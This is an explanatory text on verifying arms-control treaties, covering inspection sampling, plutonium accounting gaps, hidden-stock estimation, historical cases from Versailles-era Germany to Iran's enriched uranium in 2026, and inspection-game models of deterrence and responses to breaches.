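Even a small secret stock matters under a low ceiling. If a treaty allows each side only 20 warheads, inspectors who want a 90 per cent chance of finding one false entry have to check 18 of the 20.

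The formula also assumes that every can holds the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when the amounts vary and the operator empties as few cans as possible. Suppose the cans hold 0.8 kilograms on average, but some hold 1 kilogram. An operator who picks those cans needs to empty only eight, so the inspectors have to check about 125 cans instead of 103.

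The calculation also assumes that inspectors always recognise an empty can when they open it. If they use a quick test that detects an empty can only half the time, they need about twice as many checks, or 206 if ten cans are empty. If one can is empty, even testing all 500 once gives them only a 50 per cent chance of finding it.

An operator can exploit this by taking a little from every can. Removing 16 grams of plutonium from each of 500 cans that hold 0.8 kilograms yields 8 kilograms. Every can then holds less than declared, so any can the inspectors check will be short. But the shortfall is only 2 per cent, and a test that only detects whether plutonium is present will not reveal it. Inspectors therefore need precise measurements on a few cans to find small amounts missing from each, as well as quick tests on many cans to find large amounts missing from any one.

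### Material unaccounted for

Even precise measurements contain errors, which can make a plant appear to have lost plutonium when it has not. At the end of an accounting period, staff add what came in to the opening stock, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they can measure on site. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF. It can be positive or negative and is almost never exactly zero.

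The United States has a large gap of this kind in its own plutonium records. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944* (2012) covers 1944 to September 2009.

| | Tonnes of plutonium |
|---|---|
| Produced or acquired | 111.7 |
| Used in weapons and tests, thrown away, decayed or transferred | −14.0 |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 |
| Amount that should remain | 97.8 |
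| Amount in the inventory | 95.4 |
| Gap | 2.4 |

The gap is only about 2 per cent of the total, but it equals 300 significant quantities. In 1996 the department had reported a gap of 2.8 tonnes. It later recovered about 0.4 tonnes while cleaning out two old weapons sites, Rocky Flats in Colorado and Hanford in Washington state.

Most of the 0.9 tonnes of plutonium still missing from Rocky Flats' books probably left the plant in waste. Between 1954 and 1970, the plant recorded 332.5 kilograms of plutonium in waste that it sent to Idaho for burial, but it had no good way of measuring what was inside the containers at the time. Investigators later put the true amount at about 1,101 kilograms, or 769 kilograms more than the plant had recorded.

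The department's 2012 estimate of all the plutonium in waste was 9.7 tonnes, while its books had written off only 7.8 tonnes as waste. If both figures were right, the difference would account for 1.9 of the missing 2.4 tonnes. But the waste estimate is uncertain. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex* puts it at about 12.7 tonnes, which is 4.9 tonnes more than the books had written off and about twice the missing amount. If that is right, some other entry would have to be wrong too, such as the amount the reactors produced in the early years.

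None of this rules out theft. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plutonium Removals* (1996) says it would not be prudent to rule out theft even when a difference is small, and that staff investigate each one. It gives some reasons to suspect poor measurement instead. Plutonium sticks inside pipes and equipment, and mixed waste is hard to measure. About 68 per cent of the gap arose before the late 1960s, when instruments were worse, and the sites that handled the most plutonium had the largest gaps. But a thief might also prefer a site that handles a lot of plutonium, because a loss is harder to notice there.

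Inspectors have to decide how large a gap should set off an alarm. Suppose measurement errors at a plant have a standard deviation of 4 kilograms. If nobody steals anything, the MUF will then fall within 4 kilograms of zero about two-thirds of the time. If someone takes 8 kilograms, it will vary in the same way around 8. Assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution, the choice looks like this:

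| Alarm if MUF is above | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching a theft of 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 4 kg | 16% | 84% |
| 8 kg | 2.3% | 50% |
| 12 kg | 0.1% | 16% |

An inspectorate that used the lowest threshold at 100 honest plants would raise about 16 false alarms each time it closed their books, and governments would soon stop taking its warnings seriously. With the highest threshold, it would rarely accuse an honest plant but would miss five thefts out of six. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* recounts that an IAEA advisory group had to put numbers on both the risk of detection and the probability of a false alarm.

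Both columns improve with better instruments and worsen with larger plants. If a plant handles so much plutonium that its measurement errors have a standard deviation of 20 kilograms, the alarm threshold must be 40 kilograms to keep the chance of a false alarm at 2.3 per cent. The chance of catching a theft of 8 kilograms is then about 5 per cent.

MUF also depends on the operator's own figures. An operator who removes 8 kilograms can record the cans as full, and the books will balance. The IAEA therefore compares the operator's measurements with its inspectors' measurements of the same items, as *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards* (2016) describes. If the operator's figures are consistently higher, the books may be false even though they balance.

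The 2.4-tonne gap in the American accounts means that, under a future ceiling on plutonium or warheads, even an honest declaration could be wrong by hundreds of bombs' worth of material. A rival could not tell from the gap alone whether the United States had made accounting errors or hidden the material. The Institute for Policy Studies argues that studying the waste more closely would reduce this uncertainty, and that doing so is necessary for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals.

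### Items that are not on the list

All these methods start from records that the inspected party provides. In the sampling formula, N is the number of declared items, so hidden items are left out. Inspectors could check all 480 of South's declared missiles every year without finding any of the 40 in its disused mine. Plutonium accounts have the same weakness, since a secret reactor does not change the MUF at a declared one. A register of AI chips would have it too.

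New START inspectors could look only inside the boundaries marked on site diagrams the two sides had exchanged. START I had also allowed inspections of suspect sites, according to the Heritage Foundation. The Arms Control Association notes that New START also did not track warheads after crews had removed them from their missiles. Even a perfect count of the warheads on every deployed missile would therefore not have shown how many were in storage.

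Checking the list makes a hidden stock harder to use. If South brings a missile from the mine to a declared base for repairs, an inspector may read its identifier and find no matching entry. South also has to get the missile out of the factory without the other side noticing, or build it in a secret one. South then needs crews, spare parts and repair shops in places where inspectors have no right to go.

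## Estimating and searching for the quantity that is hidden

If North suspects that South has undeclared missiles, it can estimate how many there might be, and it can look for them. An estimate might show that about 40 missiles are missing, but not where they are. Finding ten in a mine would prove that South had lied, but there could still be 30 more elsewhere.

### The production account

To estimate a hidden stock, North adds up every missile South could have acquired and subtracts the ones it can explain:

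hidden stock = made + imported − used or destroyed − declared

This sum is a production account. North has to estimate most of the entries, so each one comes with an error.

| Entry | Best estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Made in South's factories | 640 | 30 |
| Imported | 20 | 5 |
| Fired in tests | −90 | 10 |
| Dismantled | −50 | 5 |
| Declared and checked | −480 | 0 |
| Hidden | 40 | 32 |

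If the errors are independent, some of them will cancel out. North therefore combines them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, √(30² + 5² + 10² + 5²), which is about 32. The true figure should lie within two standard deviations of the estimate about 95 per cent of the time, which gives a range from −25 to 105. South can't have fewer than zero hidden missiles, so North's range is 0 to 105.

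The treaty allows 500 missiles and South has declared 480, so South could hide 20 more and still be within the ceiling. North's range therefore includes both the possibility that South has hidden nothing and the possibility that it is far over the limit.

The range would be wider if the errors had a common cause, such as an informant who supplied most of the figures and exaggerated throughout. At worst, the errors would all be in the same direction, the combined standard deviation would be 50, and the upper end would rise to 140.

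Better information helps most on the entry with the largest error. If North halves its error on factory output, the range narrows to between 1 and 79, but halving the error on imports barely changes it.

If North knows nothing about actual output, it can use capacity instead. A factory that can cast eight rocket motors a month can't have made more than 960 in ten years. With the other entries unchanged, the hidden stock is at most 360. That limit is far above the true number if the factory often stood idle.

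### Estimating tank output from serial numbers

During the Second World War, the Allies found a better way to estimate how much German factories had made. Suppose a factory numbers its tanks from 1 to N, an army captures k of them at random, and the highest number among those captured is m.

The total must be at least m, but some tanks probably have higher numbers. Below m there are m − k numbers that nobody has seen, and the captured tanks divide them into k gaps with an average size of (m − k)/k. The gap above m should on average be about the same size, so:

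N ≈ m + (m − k)/k = m + m/k − 1

If the army captures five tanks and the highest serial number is 180, the estimate of the total is 180 + 180/5 − 1, or 215. An analyst can set an upper limit at the total, N, for which the chance that all five numbers are 180 or lower is only 5 per cent. That chance is about (180/N)⁵, so the limit is 328. With 20 captured tanks and a highest number of 205, the estimate is almost the same, at 214, but the upper limit falls to 238.

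From 1943, the Economic Warfare Division of the American embassy in London applied methods of this kind to captured German equipment. The real serial numbers were messier than those in the example because manufacturers used different blocks of numbers and left gaps between them. Gearbox numbers ran in cleaner sequences than most. Richard Ruggles and Henry Brodie published the results in 1947, alongside the earlier intelligence estimates and the production figures from German records.

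| Month | Estimate from serial numbers | Earlier intelligence estimate | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The estimate from serial numbers was 39 per cent too high for June 1940, but within 10 per cent of the true figure for the other two months. The earlier estimates were between four and eight times too high.

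The analysts could estimate production from very few tanks if each one carried many numbered parts. Two captured Panthers had 64 road wheels between them, marked with mould numbers. From these numbers the analysts estimated how many moulds were in use, and from that how many wheels the Germans could make. They estimated that 270 Panthers were made in February 1944, and the records showed 276.

The method estimates how many tanks a factory has made, which is the first line of the production account, but not how many have been lost. It also needs captured or crashed equipment, which is scarce in peacetime. A state that knows about the method can number its weapons at random, and a secret factory could use a separate series of serial numbers that never appears in the sample.

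### Ways of finding a hidden stock

Satellites and other remote sensors, which treaties call national technical means, work without the other side's permission. In June 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. Three months later, with more photographs from its first spy satellites, it cut the estimate to between 10 and 25.

Images of new construction may not reveal its purpose, as with the disputed Soviet silos. In late November 2026, Asharq Al-Awsat reported that a Washington research group, the Institute for Science and International Security, had identified a fortified site inside a mountain at Behjat Abad in central Iran. Images showed that earthworks had begun between 7 and 12 December 2025 and spoil from the tunnels had appeared by 28 April 2026. The institute thought the site might be for missiles or other major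 weapons but could not rule out a nuclear purpose.

People who have worked at a site may know its purpose. An Iranian opposition group publicly exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, before Iran had declared it. But informants can lie, and outsiders may have no way to check what they say. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball described mobile laboratories for biological weapons, and the United States used his story in its case for invading Iraq in 2003. He later admitted making it up.

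Rewards attract more informants, both honest and dishonest. The United States has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran objected that the money might tempt international inspectors to spy for Washington, which gave it another argument for keeping them out.

Purchase records are useful when a programme depends on goods that few companies sell, such as advanced AI chips. In the 1990s, UN inspectors traced Iraq's imports of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes and could not account for about 17 of them. In July 1995 it admitted producing biological warfare agents.

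The next month Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had also put the agents into bombs and missile warheads, and handed over a large collection of documents from a chicken farm. The inspectors had learned from purchase records that growth medium was missing, and the defection helped them find out what Iraq had done with it. The records would have been much less useful if Iraq had made its own growth medium or bought it through companies the inspectors didn't know about.

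Challenge inspections let inspectors visit a place that the other side has not declared. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, the host country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It can then take up to 108 hours to let them inside the site. That is long enough to move a missile, but traces of chemicals are harder to remove. Inspectors can also watch vehicles leaving the site while they wait.

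No member demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A government that demands an inspection makes a public accusation, and it may have to reveal how it learned about the site. It also needs to know where to send the inspectors, so challenge inspections work best after one of the other methods has located a suspected site.

### When a search finds nothing

An empty search is some evidence that there is nothing to find. How much depends on how likely the search was to succeed.

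Suppose North thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that South has a secret missile site. North carries out a search that would find such a site 70 per cent of the time, and finds nothing. Among 100 countries in South's position, 20 would have a site, and the search would find 14 of them and miss six. It would also find nothing in the 80 countries without a site. Six of the 86 countries where the search finds nothing would therefore have a site, so the chance that South has one falls to about 7 per cent.

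In general, if p is the belief before the search and d is the chance of finding a site that exists, the belief afterwards is:

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

| Belief before the search | Chance of finding a site | Belief after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 15% |
| 20% | 70% | 7% |
| 20% | 95% | 1% |
| 50% | 70% | 23% |
| 90% | 70% | 73% |

Two governments can therefore draw different conclusions from the same search when it finds nothing. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and spent less than four months there without finding stocks of chemical or biological weapons. The American government was already close to certain that Iraq had them, and invaded in March 2003. Its own search teams later found only chemical munitions left over from before 1991.

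A second search may add little if it misses the same sites as the first. If its 70 per cent chance of success is independent of the first search's, finding nothing again lowers the 7 per cent to about 2. But if the first search missed 30 per cent of sites because they were underground, repeating it with the same satellites would leave the figure at 7 per cent. North would then learn more from sending inspectors or looking at purchases of tunnelling equipment.

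A detection rate such as the 70 per cent is often a guess. North could test it by hiding mock sites on its own territory and seeing how many its analysts find, though South may be better at hiding things than North's engineers are.

If South refuses to allow a search, North has to estimate how likely an honest country would be to refuse. Suppose 90 per cent of countries with a secret site would refuse, but only 10 per cent of honest countries would. A refusal then raises North's estimate of the probability that South has a secret site from 20 per cent to 69 per cent. If South has recently been bombed and fears that inspectors will help choose the next targets, perhaps 60 per cent of honest countries in its position would also refuse. North's estimate then rises only to 27 per cent.

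### Germany after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers. It was also meant to stop Germany from building up a hidden reserve of trained soldiers. An army of 100,000 conscripts serving one year each would train a million men in a decade. The treaty therefore abolished conscription and required ordinary soldiers to serve for 12 years and officers for 25. With 12-year terms, the army would need only about 8,300 recruits a year.

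The treaty also limited the army to 84,000 rifles, 18,000 carbines and 288 field guns and howitzers, and barred it from having tanks, military aircraft or poison gas.

To enforce these limits, the Allies set up the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission under the French general Charles Nollet. Its officers began full operations in January 1920, inspecting barracks, depots and factories across Germany. By the usual figures, they supervised the destruction of about 33,000 guns, 87,000 machine guns and more than four million rifles and other small arms. Without most of its heavy weapons, Germany could not have fought a major war in the 1920s.

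The commission had more trouble with what Germany did not hand over. Soldiers had lost rifles at the front, sold them or taken them home, so nobody knew how many had survived the war, and an estimate based on production would have had a very wide range. German liaison officers accompanied the inspectors and often knew in advance where they were going. Some Germans, including trade unionists who feared a military coup, told the commission about secret arms stores, but they risked prosecution for treason.

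Men were even harder to count than rifles. The Allies had to extend the deadline for cutting the army to 100,000 until January 1921. Outside the army, Germany had armed police, of whom the Allies allowed 150,000, and home guard units with hundreds of thousands of members. It disbanded the home guard units in 1921 under Allied pressure. In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, and German resistance to the occupation halted most inspections. That year the German army secretly trained tens of thousands more men, some of them disguised as labour squads, in what became known as the Black Reichswehr.

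The commission carried out a general inspection between September 1924 and January 1925. It reported that Germany had kept a general staff under another name, that the army was training short-term recruits, and that the police still had a military character. Some arms factories also had machinery they should have given up.

It found much less of what Germany was doing abroad. Its inspectors had no right to work in the Soviet Union, where the German army opened a secret flying school at Lipetsk in 1925 and later a tank school near Kazan. On 3 December 1926 the Manchester Guardian exposed parts of this cooperation. Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, confirmed the secret dealings in the German parliament two weeks later.

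By then the Allies had agreed to end the inspections. Britain wanted Germany to recover and trade, and France did not want to enforce the treaty alone after its costly occupation of the Ruhr. Germany had accepted its western borders in the Locarno treaties of 1925 and joined the League of Nations in September 1926. A commission of foreign officers no longer fitted the Allies' policy toward Germany. On 12 December 1926, nine days after the Manchester Guardian's report, the Allies agreed to withdraw the commission, and it left Germany at the end of January 1927.

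The League could still investigate if a majority of its council voted to, but it never did. That left journalists and other informants as the main public check. In 1927 a Berlin newspaper exposed a secret navy fund that had put money into a film company. In 1931 a court sentenced the editor Carl von Ossietzky to 18 months in prison for publishing an article about secret military aviation in his magazine.

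Although the commission missed a good deal, the Allies knew by early 1925 that Germany was breaking the treaty in several ways. They would have learned more about Lipetsk from better inspections, but they would probably still have decided to leave, because they made that decision for political reasons when they already had evidence of cheating.

### Iran's enriched uranium

In Iran, inspectors had a precise figure for the most dangerous material and then lost the ability to check it. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, and weapons typically use about 90 per cent. Most of the enrichment work is done at the lower levels, so uranium enriched to 60 per cent is already close to weapons grade.

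In a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran accepted a ceiling on this material. It could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants use, enriched to at most 3.67 per cent. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to drop its commitments the next year. In February 2021 it also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors access to more information and more places, including some undeclared sites.

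Inspectors still visited Iran's declared enrichment plants, so they could keep an account of the uranium there. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates the stock as of 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iran, using figures from Iran, the agency's own checks between 17 May and 12 June, and the plants' past output.

| Uranium enriched to up to 60% | Kilograms |
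|---|---|
| Stock in the previous quarterly report | 408.6 |
| Increase by 13 June 2025 | 32.3 |
| Estimated stock on 13 June 2025 | 440.9 |
| Of which inspectors had verified | 432.9 |
| Of which they had not | 8.0 |

The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that, by the IAEA's yardstick, the 440.9 kilograms would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. The 8 kilograms that inspectors had not verified were about a fifth of what one weapon needs, which made this an unusually exact estimate of another country's nuclear material.

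That precision depended on what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge. Inspectors measure each cylinder once, seal it, and track it with cameras and records. As long as the seals are intact and the records agree, they can rely on that measurement instead of repeating it on each visit. After a long gap in monitoring, they have to find the cylinders and measure them again.

On 13 June Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told the IAEA that Iran would take special measures to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. The agency replied that Iran had to declare any transfer from a monitored site. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on steps to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November.

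Satellites then became one of the agency's main sources. In February 2026 it told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan that had held uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The images could not show whether the vehicles were removing cylinders, delivering them or being used to repair the tunnels. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) says the agency could give no information on the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium.

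The agency has some idea where part of the highly enriched uranium may be. Its head, Rafael Grossi, said in March 2026 that "more than half" of it was at Isfahan, according to PISM's *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium*. The Straits Times report says the agency believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, though inspectors have not checked this. If exactly 200 kilograms were there, another 240.9 kilograms would be unaccounted for, enough for about five weapons by the same measure.

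Iran may also have made more highly enriched uranium since the attacks. Before them, it had over 20,000 centrifuges installed at three enrichment plants, which the bombing destroyed or badly damaged. But the IAEA has had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so it doesn't know how many spare machines Iran has. The agency also can't locate the 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium that Iran had, which a hidden plant could enrich further.

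Iran has even declared a plant that inspectors can't find. On 12 June 2025 it told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the agency planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* concludes that Iran meant to put the plant inside the tunnels. But Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material.

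The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the heaviest fighting wound down in April. In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The referral was for older breaches, mainly Iran's failure to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. In the three months before the agency's November report, Iran let inspectors visit its Bushehr nuclear power plant twice but kept them out of its other declared facilities.

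Iran argues that it can't allow normal inspections while its nuclear sites are under threat. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand access while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). But Grossi had repeatedly said that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, and had cited resolutions that call such attacks violations of the UN Charter. Still, Iran's refusal is weaker evidence that it is hiding uranium than it would be in peacetime, because its fear of being bombed again is reasonable.

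Britain, France, Germany and the United States said in November that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning to the damaged sites and that Iran could not suspend its obligations on its own. Russia and China joined Iran in linking inspections to an end to hostilities and guarantees against further attacks. As of early December 2026, the IAEA had not verified Iran's highly enriched uranium for almost 18 months.

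If inspectors do return, they can compare what they find with the old figure. Suppose they find 300 kilograms. The other 140.9 could be under rubble or in another tunnel, or could have leaked from broken cylinders. Uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air and leaves uranium deposits, so samples might show that cylinders had burst. Working out how much had escaped would be much harder, and the inspectors might have to dig out the tunnels to find the rest.

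## Judging a breach and responding to it

Suppose inspectors find all 40 missiles in South's disused mine. Added to the 480 that South declared, these bring its total to 520, which is 20 more than the treaty allows. North has to decide whether the extra 20 matter and what to do about them.

### Any excess, or only a significant one

Under a strict standard, a 501st missile breaches a ceiling of 500. This prevents disputes over how large an excess counts as a breach, but it treats a clerical error the same as a secret arsenal. It also requires far more inspection, as the sampling formula showed.

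Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, gave senators a looser standard in 1988. He said verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. By that standard, North might tolerate 20 missiles on top of 500.

North also has to detect a larger breach early enough to respond. Suppose an excess of 100 missiles would give South a real advantage, and North needs two years to prepare a response. If South adds 20 missiles a year, it reaches 100 in five years, so North has to find out within three, when South is 60 over. If South adds 40 a year, North has to find out within six months, when South is only 20 over. At 50 a year or more, North can't respond in time unless it starts preparing before the breach. North could keep missiles in reserve to respond faster, but South may see the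 reserve as preparation for a breakout.

Critics reply that this standard tolerates steady small breaches. South could add 20 missiles a year, and no single year's addition would be significant. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* says Soviet violations were often militarily significant, and rejects the idea that they were irrelevant because they brought little advantage. It lists the SS-25 missile, which it considers a violation of SALT II, among the most serious examples.

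Secretary of State James Baker partly answered this objection in 1992, when he presented START I to the Senate. He repeated Nitze's standard and added that the United States should also be able to detect patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. Under Baker's version, North would judge the total excess over several years instead of each addition separately.

A small breach can also reveal a government's intentions. Twenty missiles hidden in a mine are more worrying than 20 that a clerk forgot to list at an open base, though the military effect is the same. North can reasonably demand an explanation for any excess and keep its most severe responses for breaches that are large, growing or deliberate.

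### When cheating does not pay

Game theorists use a simple model, the inspection game, to work out how much checking is enough to deter a cheat. South gets 0 if it complies. If it cheats, it gains b if inspectors miss the violation and loses a if they catch it. If p is the overall chance that they catch it, South's average result from cheating is:

(1 − p)b − pa

This is zero or less when:

p ≥ b/(a + b)

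If b is 1 and a is 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 20 per cent. At that rate, South would on average gain 1 four times out of five and lose 4 the fifth time, so it would break even. If the loss were only 1, inspectors would need to catch half of all violations.

The 20 per cent is the chance of catching South by any means over the whole life of the violation. If an inspection detects cheating only half the time, North has to inspect on 40 per cent of occasions to reach that figure. But inspectors have many chances to find a missile that stays in a mine for a year. A 2 per cent chance each month comes to about 22 per cent over the year.

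Inspections also make cheating less valuable, because a missile hidden from inspectors is harder to use. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) therefore accounts for how inspections affect both the value of evasion and the chance of detection.

### Why announce the inspection rate

North may do better by announcing its inspection rate than by keeping it secret. Suppose an inspection always catches cheating but lowers North's payoff by 1. A violation lowers the payoff by 10 if North misses it and by 3 if North catches it, in addition to the 1 for the inspection. A caught violation still lowers the payoff because the treaty has failed to prevent cheating.

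When the inspection rate is secret, neither side can settle on always doing the same thing. If South always complied, North would save money by not inspecting, and South would then cheat. The model has an equilibrium in which North inspects 20 per cent of the time and South cheats one time in seven, and neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. North's average loss is then 10/7, or about 1.43, whether or not it inspects.

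Now suppose North announces that it will inspect 21 per cent of the time and lets a public lottery decide when. South would lose slightly by cheating, so it complies every time. North's average loss falls to 0.21, while South's average result is zero in both cases.

The mathematician Michael Maschler published this idea in 1966. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) shows that it applies naturally to inspection, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends it to repeated violations. North announces only the rate, so South still doesn't know when the inspectors will come. North also has to bind itself, because once South complies, North will be tempted to skip inspections and save the money. A treaty rule and a lottery that South can watch would help hold North to the announced rate.

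Announcing a rate is risky if North misjudges how much South would gain from cheating. If South's gain is 2 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 33 per cent, and an announced rate of 21 per cent would lead South to cheat every time. North can allow for this by adding a safety margin, since even at a 40 per cent rate it would lose only 0.40 if South complied.

Many treaties fix the number of inspections instead, as New START did. Melvin Dresher of RAND analysed this problem in 1962. Suppose South can count the inspectors' visits, needs only one month to smuggle a batch of missiles out of its factory, and is always caught if a visit falls in that month. The table uses von Stengel's formula, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, and assumes that North times its visits as well as it can.

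| Inspections in 12 months | South's average gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.01 |

South still expects to gain something, because it can wait and cheat safely if the inspections run out early. A lottery with a 20 per cent chance of a visit each month removes that gain with an average of only 2.4 visits a year. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of visits and use a public random device. But the lottery might produce six visits one year and none the next, which would make staffing and costs harder to plan.

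### What false alarms do

An honest country also loses something if inspectors wrongly accuse it. If that loss is f and the chance of a false alarm is α, complying brings an average loss of fα instead of zero. The condition for deterrence becomes:

p ≥ (b + fα)/(a + b)

This follows from a model in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992). With b = 1, a = 4 and f = 2, a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm raises the threshold from 20 to 24 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance raises it to 40 per cent. The threshold rises because a country that complies may still be accused.

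An inspectorate can use the same numbers to help set the alarm threshold at the plutonium plant described earlier, where measurement errors have a standard deviation of 4 kilograms and a thief takes 8.

| Alarm if MUF is above | False alarms | Thefts caught | Share needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kg | 16% | 84% | 26% |
| 8 kg | 2.3% | 50% | 21% |
| 11 kg | 0.3% | 23% | 20% |
| 12 kg | 0.1% | 16% | 20% |

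The 4-kilogram alarm catches far more thefts than deterrence requires and flags many honest plants. An alarm at 11 kilograms still deters theft, with only about three false alarms per thousand checks. At 12 kilograms, a thief can expect to gain from stealing. A severe punishment therefore lets inspectors use a less sensitive alarm, provided that the thief believes the punishment will follow.

Inspectors can also reduce false alarms by waiting for more data. Avenhaus and Okada point out that if the timing of detection doesn't matter, an inspector can wait until the last stage to raise an alarm. Under Nitze's standard, timing does matter, so inspectors may have to act on weaker evidence and accept more false alarms.

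### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought arms controllers paid too much attention to detecting violations and too little to what would follow. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), he considered four possible consequences for a violator: a reaction from world opinion, a political reaction by the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further.

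Fred Iklé developed the argument in "After Detection—What?", published in Foreign Affairs in January 1961. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his claim that a state will not be deterred if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Iklé expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. An injured government might also hesitate to punish a violation if doing so would endanger policies it cared about more.

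Iklé considered restoring the military balance a weak deterrent. If South hides 100 missiles and North responds by building 100, South has lost nothing by trying. In the inspection game, this makes *a* equal to zero, so inspectors would have to catch every violation. To deter South, North has to threaten to leave it worse off than if it had complied. Iklé warned that this requires the injured country to both spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

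To add his argument to the formula, suppose North responds to a detected violation with probability r and otherwise lets South keep its gain. South then expects no net gain from cheating when p × r is at least b/(a + b). With a threshold of 20 per cent and a 70 per cent chance of detection, North has to respond at least 29 per cent of the time. If it responds less than 20 per cent of the time, even perfect inspections won't deter South.

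The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, banned all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, a ceiling of zero. Inspections ended in May 2001, as the treaty provided, and The Foreign Service Journal (2020) argues that this left the treaty vulnerable to violation.

The United States detected a prohibited Russian missile and began raising the matter with Moscow in 2013. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), the meetings made little progress because Russia denied the violation. The Heritage Foundation's *Russian Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* explains that Washington withheld details to protect its intelligence sources, and Russian officials then said they needed more information before they could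 answer. The United States later identified the missile by its Russian designation, 9M729.

By early 2017 American officials said that Russia had deployed a missile that violated the INF Treaty. Thielmann (2017) reports in *Can the INF Treaty Survive?* that General Paul Selva, the second-highest-ranking US officer, told Congress he saw no sign that Moscow intended to return to compliance. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

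This largely supports Iklé, since Russia had several years after detection to finish and deploy the missile with few consequences. But a faster response might not have stopped the deployment. Russian leaders had complained for years that neighbours such as China could have missiles that the treaty denied to Russia, so they may have valued the missile more than the treaty.

An earlier case ended better. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences prohibited it. The Reagan administration said in 1988 that it could not conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons until the Soviet Union resolved the problem. In 1989 Moscow admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The American threat was credible because it required only a refusal to sign, and it mattered because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a treaty. He was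 also trying to improve relations, so the threat was probably only part of the reason Moscow agreed.

### From a query to withdrawal

A government that suspects a breach can start with a mild response and go further if that fails.

1. Query: It asks for an explanation in private. An honest government can correct a mistake without embarrassment, though a dishonest one may learn what the other side knows.
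2. Joint commission: Officials from both sides meet in a body that the treaty created for disputes. In the 1970s Moscow used the SALT commission to complain that shelters over American missile silos blocked its satellites' view, and the United States later made them smaller. But neither side can outvote the other. The United States called a meeting of the INF commission in October 2016, and Russia still denied the breach.
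3. Matching step: The injured party stops meeting an equivalent obligation or builds an equivalent weapon. It can reverse the step if the other side returns to compliance. Iklé's objection to merely restoring the balance applies here.
4. Sanction: The injured party restricts trade, finance or particular companies. Roberts reports that the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to change North Korea's decisions in the nuclear crisis of the early 1990s. But North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, so the success did not last.
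5. Withdrawal: The injured party leaves the agreement, which also frees the violator from its limits and ends any inspections. A speaker at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing argued that it was easier to expose and counter INF violations from inside the treaty.

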